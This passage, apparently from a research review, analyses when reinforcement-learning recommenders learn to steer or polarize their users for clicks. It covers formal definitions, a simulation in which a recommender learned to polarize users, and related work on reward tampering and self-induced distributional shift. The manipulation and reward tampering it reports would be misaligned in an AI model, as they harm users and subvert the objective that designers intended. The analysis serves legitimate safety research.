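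A diagram of one component can also miss an incentive that arises from the system as a whole. Many reinforcement learners have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns to predict the reward that will follow each action. The actor's only objective is a good score from the critic. Its choice affects the state of the world, but the diagram has no path from the state to the score, so by the single-agent criterion the actor has no incentive to control the state. Everitt and colleagues point out that the actor nevertheless behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic learned its scores from real rewards. A recommender that ranks items by a learned estimate of their long-run value, as in Ie and colleagues' design, divides the work similarly, so its ranking step looks myopic in a diagram of that step alone.

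### Influence without an incentive

A recommender may still change its users even when the diagram correctly rules out an incentive to do so. For example, if a user who likes gardening already has a 0.6 chance of clicking on outrage content, a myopic recommender will show it to them, and three items later that chance will be 0.9. This recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user state, but it has the same effect on the user as a recommender with that incentive.

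Armstrong and Gorman raised this objection to the theory, which then used the term "control incentive". Its developers agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no incentive on it. They added the word "instrumental" to distinguish controlling a variable as a means to reward from controlling it as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman were not fully satisfied, and replied that an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating a variable whenever that variable carries information about its reward. Carey and colleagues had themselves warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. Clicks on outrage, for example, are a fairly good proxy for a taste for outrage.

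Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found the same problem in a simulation whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences drifted even when the recommender picked topics at random, and an accurate recommender made them drift faster because it showed people more of the same thing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) responds to cases like this with a broader notion of an incentive to influence, which also covers effects that the narrower theory would class as accidental. The broader notion is better for predicting whether users will change, but the narrower one is closer to Russell's claim that the algorithm gets its clicks by changing the user.

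### Which recommenders meet the criterion

Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that learnable tampering is "practically uniformly present" among leading reinforcement-learning recommenders. Their diagram implies that at least the path to tampering exists for any recommender whose rewards extend past the next response and whose users can change.

The criterion covers many systems that few people worry about. A recipe app that aims for repeat visits has the path, and so does a language course that picks each exercise to improve a pupil's later scores. The language course is meant to change the learner. Replacing clicks with a better measure doesn't remove the path. If a platform rewarded its recommender for how satisfied users said they were a month later, the recommendations could still affect those answers by changing the users. The criterion distinguishes long-horizon recommenders from myopic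 ones, but it is little help in comparing long-horizon recommenders with each other.

Definition 1 is stricter than requiring the path alone, because it also requires that some change in the user would increase reward. But it sets no minimum for the increase, and Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably for what θ contains. Freitas-Groff's viewer, who learns that a YouTube channel exists and then watches its videos, has acquired a new belief that leads to clicks. On a literal reading of the definition, the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ and tampering is learnable for it, and the same would be true of nearly any commercial recommender.

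The diagram cannot be used to identify the recommenders that have much to gain from steering their users, because it leaves out how far recommendations change people and how many extra clicks the changed people produce. It is more informative when there is no path from recommendations through the user state to the reward, since the incentive needs both the arrow from recommendations to the user state and the route from the user state to the reward. It also shows a designer where a path could be cut. Carey and colleagues think little can be done about the arrow, since people will be affected by what they read, but a designer can change what the system is rewarded for. One way is to use path-specific objectives, which leave out of the reward whatever an action gains by changing the user.

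## Which kinds of influence count as tampering

A recommender that would get more reward by steering its users may still never learn to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add Definition 2, which applies to the trained policy, π. It compares π with a hypothetical policy, π′, which the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The recommender "exploits" user tampering if and only if π and π′ recommend different items in at least one state.

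In the gardening and outrage example, removing the effect on the user keeps the chance of a click on outrage at 0.3, so π′ shows gardening every time. A long-horizon recommender that has found the best policy shows outrage from the first item, so it exploits tampering. A recommender that never discovered this strategy would show gardening with or without the effect on the user, so it would not be exploiting tampering, even though tampering would still be learnable for it under Definition 1.

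### Six hard cases

Definition 2 gives the expected answer for outrage. However, it covers any difference between π and π′, and a recommender can have harmless reasons to take its effect on the user into account. In each case below, a user sees ten items. The recommender has learned the policy that earns the most clicks over all ten, except in the narrowing case, where it is myopic, and in the last case, where the company rewards the average click rate among users who stay.

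| Case | Learned policy (π) | Policy without influence (π′) | Exploits tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom: cooking videos get a click with probability 0.5, but 0.3 straight after another cooking video. Sport always gets 0.4. | alternates | all cooking | yes |
| Skill: concert clips get 0.5. Guitar lessons start at 0.3, and each lesson adds 0.1, up to 0.9. | all lessons | all clips | yes |
| New channel: familiar channels get 0.5. A woodworking channel gets 0.3 the first time and 0.8 after that. | all woodworking | all familiar | yes |
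| Restraint: ordinary astronomy videos get 0.5 and sensational ones 0.7, but after one sensational video every astronomy video gets 0.3. | ordinary until the last item | all sensational | yes |
| Narrowing: cooking gets 0.5 and each cooking video adds 0.02. Sport always gets 0.4. | all cooking | all cooking | no |
| Driving users away: Carol clicks 2% of items and Dave 60%. Carol will leave if the feed is bad enough. | gives Carol a bad feed | gives Carol a bad feed | no |

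The boredom case shouldn't count as tampering, because the recommender is working around a temporary reaction and the user likes cooking as much as ever. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of someone who doesn't want breakfast right after eating it, and questions whether this is a real change in what the person values. Definition 2 covers boredom if the modeller makes it part of the user state θ. But the modeller could instead let the recommender's record of how many cooking videos it has shown directly lower the chance of a click. Users would then get bored in both worlds, π and π′ would match, and Definition 2 wouldn't cover boredom.

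Boredom also creates a conflict between the two definitions. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard learnability (Definition 1) as necessary for tampering. But a myopic recommender that knows what it showed last would also alternate, because sport is more likely to get a click right after a cooking video. If boredom is part of θ, this recommender exploits tampering under Definition 2 even though it has no instrumental goal to affect the user. Requiring both definitions to hold would remove the conflict.

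The guitar lessons have the same probabilities as the outrage items, so no test based only on policies could tell them apart. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues more generally that changing the story but not the mathematics can make an influence look good or bad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use a similar case against Kasirzadeh and Evans, whom they describe as classing all intentional influence as manipulative. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises, like a language course, would be useless if it left its students unchanged. People can also consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to learn more maths. I would not count the lessons as tampering if the user had signed up to learn the guitar. Someone who came for concert clips has more reason to complain, even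 if they end up enjoying the lessons.

Showing the woodworking channel shouldn't usually count either, if the user has only learned that a good channel exists. Definition 2 does distinguish finding a taste from creating one, which is impossible from click records alone. Suppose that one user in five would already click 80% of woodworking videos, that the others would click none, and that no recommendation changes anyone's tastes. Trying one video on a new user loses 0.34 expected clicks, but it gains 0.43 on average over the other nine items by identifying the enthusiasts. The recommender would run the same trial in the world without influence, so the trial isn't tampering.

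Oddly, the recommender counts as exploiting tampering when it withholds the video that would put the user off astronomy, because it would show that video constantly if it did no damage. Withholding a video shouldn't count when it spares the user a bad one. But protecting a preference isn't always harmless, since the recommender might also hide a good documentary that would end someone's interest in UFO videos. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, warn that having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive, because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments or evidence.

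In the narrowing case, cooking is the best choice for the next click in both worlds, so the policies match. But in the real world the user's chance of clicking a cooking video rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If tampering is a strategy, Definition 2 is right to exclude this change in the user. Farquhar and colleagues say that such side effects are safe only if the user state is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it at random. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be relatively stable.

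A small change to the narrowing case reverses the answer. If each sport video also added 0.02 to the chance of a click on sport, six sport videos in a row would raise that chance to 0.52. The myopic recommender would then show sport in a state where π′ would still show cooking. One such state is enough to satisfy Definition 2, even if the recommender shows cooking from the start and never reaches that state.

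Driving Carol away raises the average click rate from 31% to 60%. Definition 2 doesn't count this as tampering, because it removes only the effect of recommendations on preferences, and Carol would leave with her tastes unchanged whether or not that effect was removed. Krueger and colleagues group the loss of users and changes in their interests under "auto-induced distributional shift", which is any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Driving Carol away improves the score without serving anyone better, but it doesn't tamper with her opinions. The company could prevent her from being driven away by rewarding total clicks, since Carol and Dave together produce 6.2 clicks over ten items each and Dave alone produces 6.0.

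### Differences that arise by chance

Definition 2 assumes that a learning process produces one particular policy. In practice, training involves random exploration and a random sequence of users, so two runs in the same world can produce policies that differ in some states. When Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their simulated recommender, it converged on the same strategy each time, but "with small natural variations". The recommender rarely or never visits many of the simulation's nearly two million states, so it has little basis for choosing well in them, and its choices there could easily differ from run to run.

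Taken literally, the definition could cover a recommender whose influence on users is too weak to matter. Using the same random numbers in both worlds wouldn't solve this, because one different click early in training changes the data that follow.

It would be better to train the recommender many times in each world and compare the two distributions of policies. Suppose that in some state, 96 out of 100 runs choose outrage in the world with influence, and 4 out of 100 do in the world without it. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. But 55 and 45 could easily differ by chance, because the number of heads in two batches of 100 coin flips differs by ten or more nearly one time in five.

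Comparing the distributions state by state would still produce false alarms. A test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time would flag about 100,000 of two million states even if influence made no difference. Comparing something like the share of outrage in users' feeds makes more sense, because it gives little weight to states that users rarely reach and measures how much influence has changed the policy as well as whether it has.

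### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would increase performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

For example, the incentive to drive users away is present if some kinds of user are easier to predict than others and the company measures accuracy. It may be hidden from a myopic learner, which doesn't account for how its choices affect who comes back. Another process that tunes the learner may account for this, and the incentive is then revealed to that process. The system may still not pursue a revealed incentive, because it's too hard to predict which recommendations will drive people away or because changing the tastes of those who stay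 is more rewarding.

These terms fit the four premises fairly well. An incentive to steer users is present when influence and payoff hold, credit reveals it, and discovery leads the learner to pursue it. Under Definition 1, tampering is learnable when the incentive is both present and revealed. Definition 2 is an attempt to specify when a learner pursues it.

When a causal diagram shows no instrumental control incentive for a myopic recommender, Krueger and colleagues would say that the incentive is present but hidden. Their wording is more useful to an engineer because it is a reminder that changing the training method could reveal the incentive, even with the same users and measure of success.

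A recommender that doesn't steer its users may still have an incentive to do so. It may have had too little data or capacity to learn the strategy, or have missed it by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built extremely simple test environments, in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Intent, covertness and harm

People usually mean more by "manipulation" than a policy that takes its effect on the user into account. Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort existing accounts of manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Definition 1 is about incentives, and Definition 2 is close to a test of intent.

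On their account, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is hard to turn into a measurement. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the agent performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model of the world and utility function, but a recommender that uses Q-learning has no explicit model of the world to check.

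Carroll, Chan and colleagues also discuss a test that needs less access to the system. Zachary Kenton and others count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Definition 2 is a narrower version of this criterion, limited to influence on a user's preferences.

A test of intent helps exclude accidents. A recommender exploring at random might show someone a run of outrage items that polarizes them, and never do it again. This would count as manipulation if the definition required only an incentive, covertness and harm. That seems wrong to Carroll, Chan and colleagues because the behaviour isn't systematic.

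A strict requirement of intent may exclude too much, though. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators needn't be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that maximizes clicks without checking what its feed does to people fits that description fairly well. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could attribute intention to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, or could instead require that the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. A company that knew its myopic feed was narrowing people's tastes might then be responsible for the harm, even though the feed isn't exploiting tampering under Definition 2.

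Definitions of manipulation also commonly include covertness. Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Carroll, Chan and colleagues agree that covertness is probably necessary. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user.

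Covertness does little to distinguish one recommender from another, because few users know why a feed has shown them a particular item. It may also be too strict a requirement. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, consider it a good proxy for manipulation but point out that guilt trips can manipulate people. The target of a guilt trip often knows what is happening. Definition 2 ignores covertness. If the app told its guitar student that the lessons were meant to turn them into a regular user, most of the objection to it might disappear, but π and π′ would be the same.

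Harm is the hardest feature to define, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with their initial state would make every change harmful, including learning something from the news. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence by instead comparing users with how they would have changed without the recommender. A policy influences a person if the likely course of their preferences and beliefs differs from what it would be under an "inaction policy". Unlike Definition 2, which compares two worlds, this definition compares two policies in the same world. If inaction means a feed of varied, ordinary videos, the narrowing case counts as influence, but the restraint case doesn't until the last item.

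But it's unclear what inaction would be for a recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether it means random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. They also point out that users might have become more polarized without the recommender, so inaction may not be a good baseline.

A recommender can harm users without changing their preferences. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes users who stay on a platform when they don't want to, because its recommendations are engaging. The harm might be as small as not doing the laundry, but it can add up to years of scrolling. These users' preferences may not have changed, so this can happen without user tampering. In contrast, the guitar student may be better off for the recommender's influence, although the recommender exploits tampering under Definition 2.

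### Tampering with the user or with the reward

"Tampering" has an older use in AI safety, for agents that interfere with their own rewards. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) describe reward tampering as changing the objective to match the world, when an agent would normally change the world to match its objective. Their example is a small grid in which an agent should collect diamonds and not rocks, and some tiles control how much reward each object earns. A standard reinforcement learner earns the most reward by using the tiles to make both objects valuable and then collecting everything. The agent could also tamper with the input to its reward function, for example by sticking a picture in front of its camera.

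Suppose a recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. If it altered the code so that each click scored 2, that would be reward-function tampering. If it made the log record clicks that nobody had made, that would be input tampering. If it makes a user more interested in outrage, each click still scores 1 and the log is still accurate, but the probability that showing an outrage item leads to a click has changed. That probability is part of the transition function T, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering a form of "transition tampering".

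The paper gives two further reasons for distinguishing user tampering from reward-function tampering. First, reward-function tampering occurs when the reward in use drifts away from an intended reward that the agent's actions don't affect. A user's interests have no such fixed setting, because the recommendations themselves can change them. Second, several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden variables don't affect the next recorded state, whereas a user's interests affect every click.

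Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the user as part of the environment, not the reward function, because the rule that turns clicks into rewards is explicit. They still find it intuitive that the user is in effect part of the reward function, since the user decides whether each recommendation earns a reward. Everitt and Hutter's category of feedback tampering gives this view some support. In feedback tampering, an agent manipulates a user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without benefiting the user. The category applies to systems that learn their reward function from feedback, but a click that earns a reward directly plays much the same role. Their work also shows that reward-function tampering depends on which part of the environment someone interprets as the reward function, which the Markov decision process alone doesn't settle.

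*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adopts the interpretation that Kasirzadeh and Evans reject, and gives each state of the user a separate reward function. In its example, Bob at first rates conspiracy content at −100, but rates it at 100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A recommender that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if its horizon is longer than two steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Bob would never have wanted this before he was converted, but afterward he would want it to continue.

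A recommender that maximizes the sum of rewards has the same best policy under both interpretations. In the outrage example, we can say either that each click is always worth 1 and the chance of a click rises from 0.3 to 0.9, or that the user's rating of an outrage item rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The total over ten items is 6.9 either way.

The disagreement matters when we ask whether the recommender has done what the company wanted. If the company only wants clicks, steering users towards clicking achieves that. If clicks are supposed to indicate what users value, steering also changes the standard by which the company judges the recommender, which is close to what Everitt and Hutter mean by reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans are right about where the change happens in the code, but treating the user as part of the environment doesn't settle whose evaluation should count. Simply adding up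 the clicks means accepting the user's judgement after the recommender has changed it.

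## A simulated recommender that learns to polarize its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm, rewarded only for clicks, would find a steering strategy by itself. They trained a recommender on a small simulated political news feed whose users could become more partisan. They built three of the four premises (influence, payoff and credit) into the simulation and left the fourth, discovery, to the learner.

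### Five users and three sources

The recommender shows a user thirty posts, one at a time, and picks each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. The user state θ consists of the user's probabilities of clicking a post from each of the three sources. The recommender observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked.

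Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five users, drawing one at random for each session. The strong-left user clicks on left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts with probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The moderate-left user's probabilities are (0.3, 0.25, 0.1) and the centrist's are (0.2, 0.4, 0.2). The strong-right and moderate-right users mirror the two on the left.

The simulated users become more partisan when they see the other side's posts. Each right-wing post that the recommender shows to a left-wing user multiplies that user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by a polarization factor, p, whether or not they click it. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew p uniformly from the range 1.01 to 1.10 and capped click probabilities at 0.75. They describe the cap as arbitrary, but they thought a user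 who clicked every post from their own side would be implausibly extreme. The simulation has no way to polarize centrist users or to reverse the polarization of other users.

### What polarizing a user is worth

Suppose p is always 1.1 and the recommender has already identified its user as the strong-left user. A right-wing post gets 0.1 expected clicks and a left-wing post gets 0.4, so showing the right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks. It also raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.44. At 0.04 extra clicks per post, the recommender makes up the loss after 7.5 more left-wing posts.

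Further right-wing posts compound the effect, and the seventh takes the probability to the cap. Showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones gives an expected 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 for showing left-wing posts throughout. An eighth right-wing post would lower the expected total because the probability is already at the cap.

This example uses a factor of 1.1, the top of the range, which favors steering. The table compares this case with the mean factor of 1.055.

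| Right-wing posts shown first | Chance of a click on left-wing posts afterwards, p = 1.1 | Total clicks, p = 1.1 | Chance of a click on left-wing posts afterwards, p = 1.055 | Total clicks, p = 1.055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.9 | 0.42 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 15.6 | 0.50 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 17.95 | 0.58 | 14.1 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 15.4 | 0.72 | 14.8 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 13.4 | 0.75 | 13.4 |

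At the mean factor, it takes 13.6 left-wing posts to make up for the clicks lost by showing the first right-wing post. The best plan opens with eleven right-wing posts and gets 23% more clicks than showing only left-wing posts, compared with 50% more when p is 1.1. If p were below about 1.026, thirty posts would be too few to make up for the clicks lost to even one right-wing post. In a session of 300 posts, that threshold would fall to about 1.0025, so the recommender could gain clicks by exploiting a much weaker influence.

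The cap reduces the payoff from steering. If the probability could rise to 1, the best plan at p = 1.1 would be ten right-wing posts followed by twenty guaranteed clicks, for a total of 21.

The payoff also differs between users. The next table gives the best plan for each left-wing user and the centrist, again with p at its mean and a recommender that has already identified the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the last two users out of training and later used them as a test.

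| User | Click probabilities (left, centre, right) | Clicks from favourite source only | Clicks from best plan | Right-wing posts in best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 11 |
| Moderate left | 0.3, 0.25, 0.1 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 14 |
| Centrist | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Extremely left | 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 7 |
| Left anti-centrist | 0.35, 0.05, 0.2 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 14 |

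The recommender gains least from the most partisan user, who is already close to the cap and rarely clicks the right-wing posts that would push them further. It gains most from the left-wing user who also likes some right-wing posts, because it loses few clicks while polarizing that user.

### The learned policy

A real recommender has to work out who its user is and discover the polarizing effect by trial and error. Kasirzadeh and Evans used plain Q-learning for this because it was unlikely to miss a steering strategy that earned more reward. After training, they ran 10,000 sessions with each user and plotted how often the recommender chose each source at each point in the session.

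With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom click them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not simply learned to push everyone to the left.

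The opening stage cannot be an exact mirror image, though, because the recommender has no record of any new user and so shows everyone the same first post. If that post is left-wing, it gives the recommender some information about the user and, if the user is right-wing, also begins to polarize them.

The centrist serves as a control, because no post can change that user. The recommender showed the centrist all three sources, roughly in proportion to the user's initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the recommender had recognized it could not tamper with this user. The proportions are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a recommender that had learned the centrist's tastes would show only centrist posts. Those would earn 12 clicks on average, compared with about 9 for a strictly proportional mix. The mixture may just mean that the recommender often could not tell which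 user it had.

The recommender also used the same three stages on four users who were not part of its training. Two were extreme partisans, and two clicked posts from both wings but hardly any from the centre. This is a fairly mild test of whether the strategy generalizes, because the new users become polarized by the same rule as the training users. The recommender also sees only counts of posts and clicks, so a new user mostly produces records like those from training.

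Kasirzadeh and Evans inferred tampering from the learned policy, which shows many posts that the user is unlikely to click and then switches to posts from the other side. They did not train a second recommender in a world where posts leave users unchanged, the comparison that Definition 2 calls for. Their inference still seems sound. If posts had no influence, showing the strong-left user seven right-wing posts would lose 2.1 clicks, and a recommender that had already learned the user's preferences would gain nothing by showing so many.

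### The small gain in clicks

The learned policy earned about as many clicks as a crude baseline, which picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then always shows the source with the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training produced a polarizing policy each time they repeated it, even though policies not built around polarizing people could have earned about as many clicks.

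A rough calculation suggests why the rewards were so close. Suppose the recommender uses its first eight posts, half left-wing and half centrist, to identify the strong-left user. It then shows seven right-wing posts and fifteen left-wing ones. With p at its mean, the three stages yield 2.0, 0.7 and 8.7 expected clicks, or 11.4 in total. If it skips the right-wing posts and shows 22 left-wing ones after the first stage, the expected total is 10.8. Steering adds only 0.6 clicks because identifying the user takes about a quarter of the session, which leaves less time to gain clicks from polarizing them. Seven is the best number of right-wing posts in this calculation, but five, six or eight would do almost as well.

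The baseline also polarizes people. On average, 3.3 of its ten random posts are right-wing, and these raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing posts from 0.4 to about 0.48. If the baseline then settles on left-wing posts, it earns about 11.7 clicks, of which 1.7 come from the accidental polarization. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy may show some polarizing posts by chance. The baseline's reward is therefore not a measure of how well a harmless policy would do. The figure of 10.8 clicks is a fairer estimate for the strong-left user, and steering improves on it by about 6%.

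A 6% gain would interest a company, but a learner could easily miss it because the number of clicks in one of these sessions typically varies by two or three from chance alone. Telling the two policies apart takes a few hundred sessions of each with the same type of user, and the recommender doesn't know the user's type. Tabular Q-learning managed it in a simulation that could supply as many sessions as it needed. It is unclear from this experiment whether a deep learner would too. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for a replication with deep Q-learning, the method most large reinforcement-learning recommenders use.

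They also didn't compare the long-horizon recommender with a myopic one that has the same record of the user. A myopic recommender would show some right-wing posts to left-wing users because it hadn't yet learned their tastes, and those posts would polarize them. The difference in polarization between the two recommenders' users would measure how much polarization the longer horizon causes.

### The evidence for the polarizing rule

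The recommender could learn to polarize users only because the simulation includes a rule that posts from the other side polarize them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model highly simplified and say they intend it only as an environment in which tampering is possible. Their inspiration was a Twitter field experiment that Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*.

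Bail and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in the United States who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. They told people that it would retweet 24 messages a day but didn't say what the messages would be. Democrats were offered an account that retweeted conservative politicians, commentators and organizations, and Republicans were offered a liberal one. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets, which let the researchers check who was reading them.

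At the end, everyone again answered ten questions about policy, which placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The Republicans who received the offer, including those who turned it down, became 0.12 points more conservative than they would otherwise have been. For the 53 who answered every question about the tweets correctly, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal overall, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

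The simulation's rule applies equally to both sides, although Bail and colleagues found a clear effect only among Republicans. It also treats a change in policy opinions as a change in clicking, but the experiment didn't measure clicking. Someone may become more conservative without clicking conservative posts more often.

The most important difference is the size of the effect. In the simulation, seven posts are enough to raise a user's chance of clicking their own side's posts by 45%. The Twitter accounts retweeted about 720 messages to produce an average shift of 0.12 points out of seven. Nobody knows how to convert that into clicks, but suppose 720 opposing posts raised the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by 10%. Each right-wing post would then add about 0.00005 to the chance of a click on each later post, so it would take about 5,700 later posts to make up for the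 0.3 clicks lost by showing it. With γ = 0.999, the weights on all future posts add up to only about 1,000, however long the user stays, so polarizing this user would lower the recommender's discounted total of clicks.

It also isn't clear that the effect occurs outside the conditions of that experiment. Bail and colleagues paid people to read posts they might otherwise have ignored, and could not identify why Republicans reacted as they did. They could not rule out that more political content of any kind would have had the same effect, or that Republicans were reacting against the political elites whose messages the account retweeted.

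Later experiments have mostly found no similar backlash. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a field experiment on Facebook in which news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users during the 2020 US presidential election. These users saw more from the other side, but the researchers detected no change in eight measures, including ideological extremity and hostility to the other party. In Turkey, Akbiyik, Bowles and colleagues (2023) got people to follow media from outside their own political camp for seven months. The participants read more of these outlets, and the effects on their attitudes varied.

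Reviews of the field are more compatible with the rule. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* notes that contact between hostile groups tends to moderate people's views offline but does not seem to do so online. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) examined 496 articles and found that a clear majority of those on polarization linked it to digital media use. However, its analysis of causal evidence included only 24 of the articles, and using digital media is not the same as reading opposing views.

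The simulation depends on people clicking more on their own side's posts after seeing the other side's, but none of these studies measured that. At most, we can say that the effect is probably small on average and may exist for some groups and not others. This is a good reason to doubt that a real recommender would use this particular strategy, but not to doubt the learning result, because the algorithm could equally well exploit other content that had the same effect on some other taste.

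One advantage of the rule is that it makes the polarizing posts different from the ones the user wants, so steering is easy to see. Suppose instead that each left-wing post raised the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by 5.5%. The recommender would show left-wing posts from the first turn, the user would reach the cap after twelve of them, and the thirty posts would get about 20 clicks. A recommender that optimized only for the next click would do the same once it had learned the user's tastes. Polarization of this kind might be more common in practice, but the simulation could not have distinguished it from showing users what they already like.

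### Rewarding a recommender for changing beliefs

Matthew Sparr's master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) starts from the experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, in which the recommender polarized users because doing so brought clicks. Sparr asked what would happen if an operator instead designed the reward specifically to change users' beliefs.

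Sparr's simulated users have political beliefs along a spectrum, and most start on one side or the other. The thesis draws on earlier models of opinion in which content can pull readers towards it or push them away, so it includes both persuasion and the backlash that Bail and colleagues found. Sparr compared an agent rewarded for polarizing users with one rewarded for depolarizing them, one meant not to manipulate anyone, a random agent and a baseline agent.

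If the polarizing agent succeeds, that is evidence that the influence premise holds within the simulation and that reinforcement learning can find a way to use the influence. It isn't evidence for the payoff premise, because the designer rewarded the agent for changing users' beliefs, whether or not the changed users clicked more. The simulation illustrates the danger of an operator with a political aim, whereas user tampering requires only an operator who wants clicks. Sparr doesn't claim that anyone is doing this now, or even that it would be possible with current methods, and presents the thesis as a warning about where the technology could lead.

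Sparr's users can also leave the platform, and the thesis compares the agents by how many users they lose as well as by click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users always stay for all thirty posts, even if the posts don't interest them. This difference matters because a strategy that begins by showing people posts they don't want to click could drive some of them away.

Suppose the strong-left user has a 5% chance of leaving after each post they ignore. With p at its mean, a recommender that shows only left-wing posts gets an average of 8.0 clicks before the session ends or the user leaves. One that opens with seven right-wing posts gets 8.4, so steering still increases clicks, though by less than before. If the chance of leaving is 10%, the averages are 5.6 and 5.0, and even a single right-wing post at the start reduces the total. A recommender trained on users with a 10% chance of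 leaving would learn not to shift their politics, because too many of them would leave before it got the extra clicks.

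## How short-sighted recommenders can pick up the same incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarized users to increase later clicks. A myopic recommender isn't trained to maximize later clicks, but Krueger and colleagues found that myopic training can still fail to prevent user tampering. An outer process usually chooses a learner's settings, compares it with other versions and decides which to keep. If that process measures rewards over a longer period than the learner does, it may select for tampering that the learner's own training doesn't reward.

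### Changing users and changing who stays

Most machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the examples it will see next. When they do, Krueger and colleagues call the resulting change in the data auto-induced distributional shift, which they divide into two forms. In concept shift, the same people come to want different things. Reading a fake news story, for example, makes people more likely to believe it and so, presumably, more interested in similar stories. In covariate shift, the mix of people changes. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones.

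Neither form is bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of an imminent crash is meant to make its own predictions false. Problems arise when a system's score can rise in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions can improve its score by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues wrote two "unit tests", small checks of a single behaviour, to find out which learners exploit such shifts. In each test, a learner can improve its score by influencing its own future, and it passes if it doesn't do so.

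In each round of the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers without any inputs, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers are random draws centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

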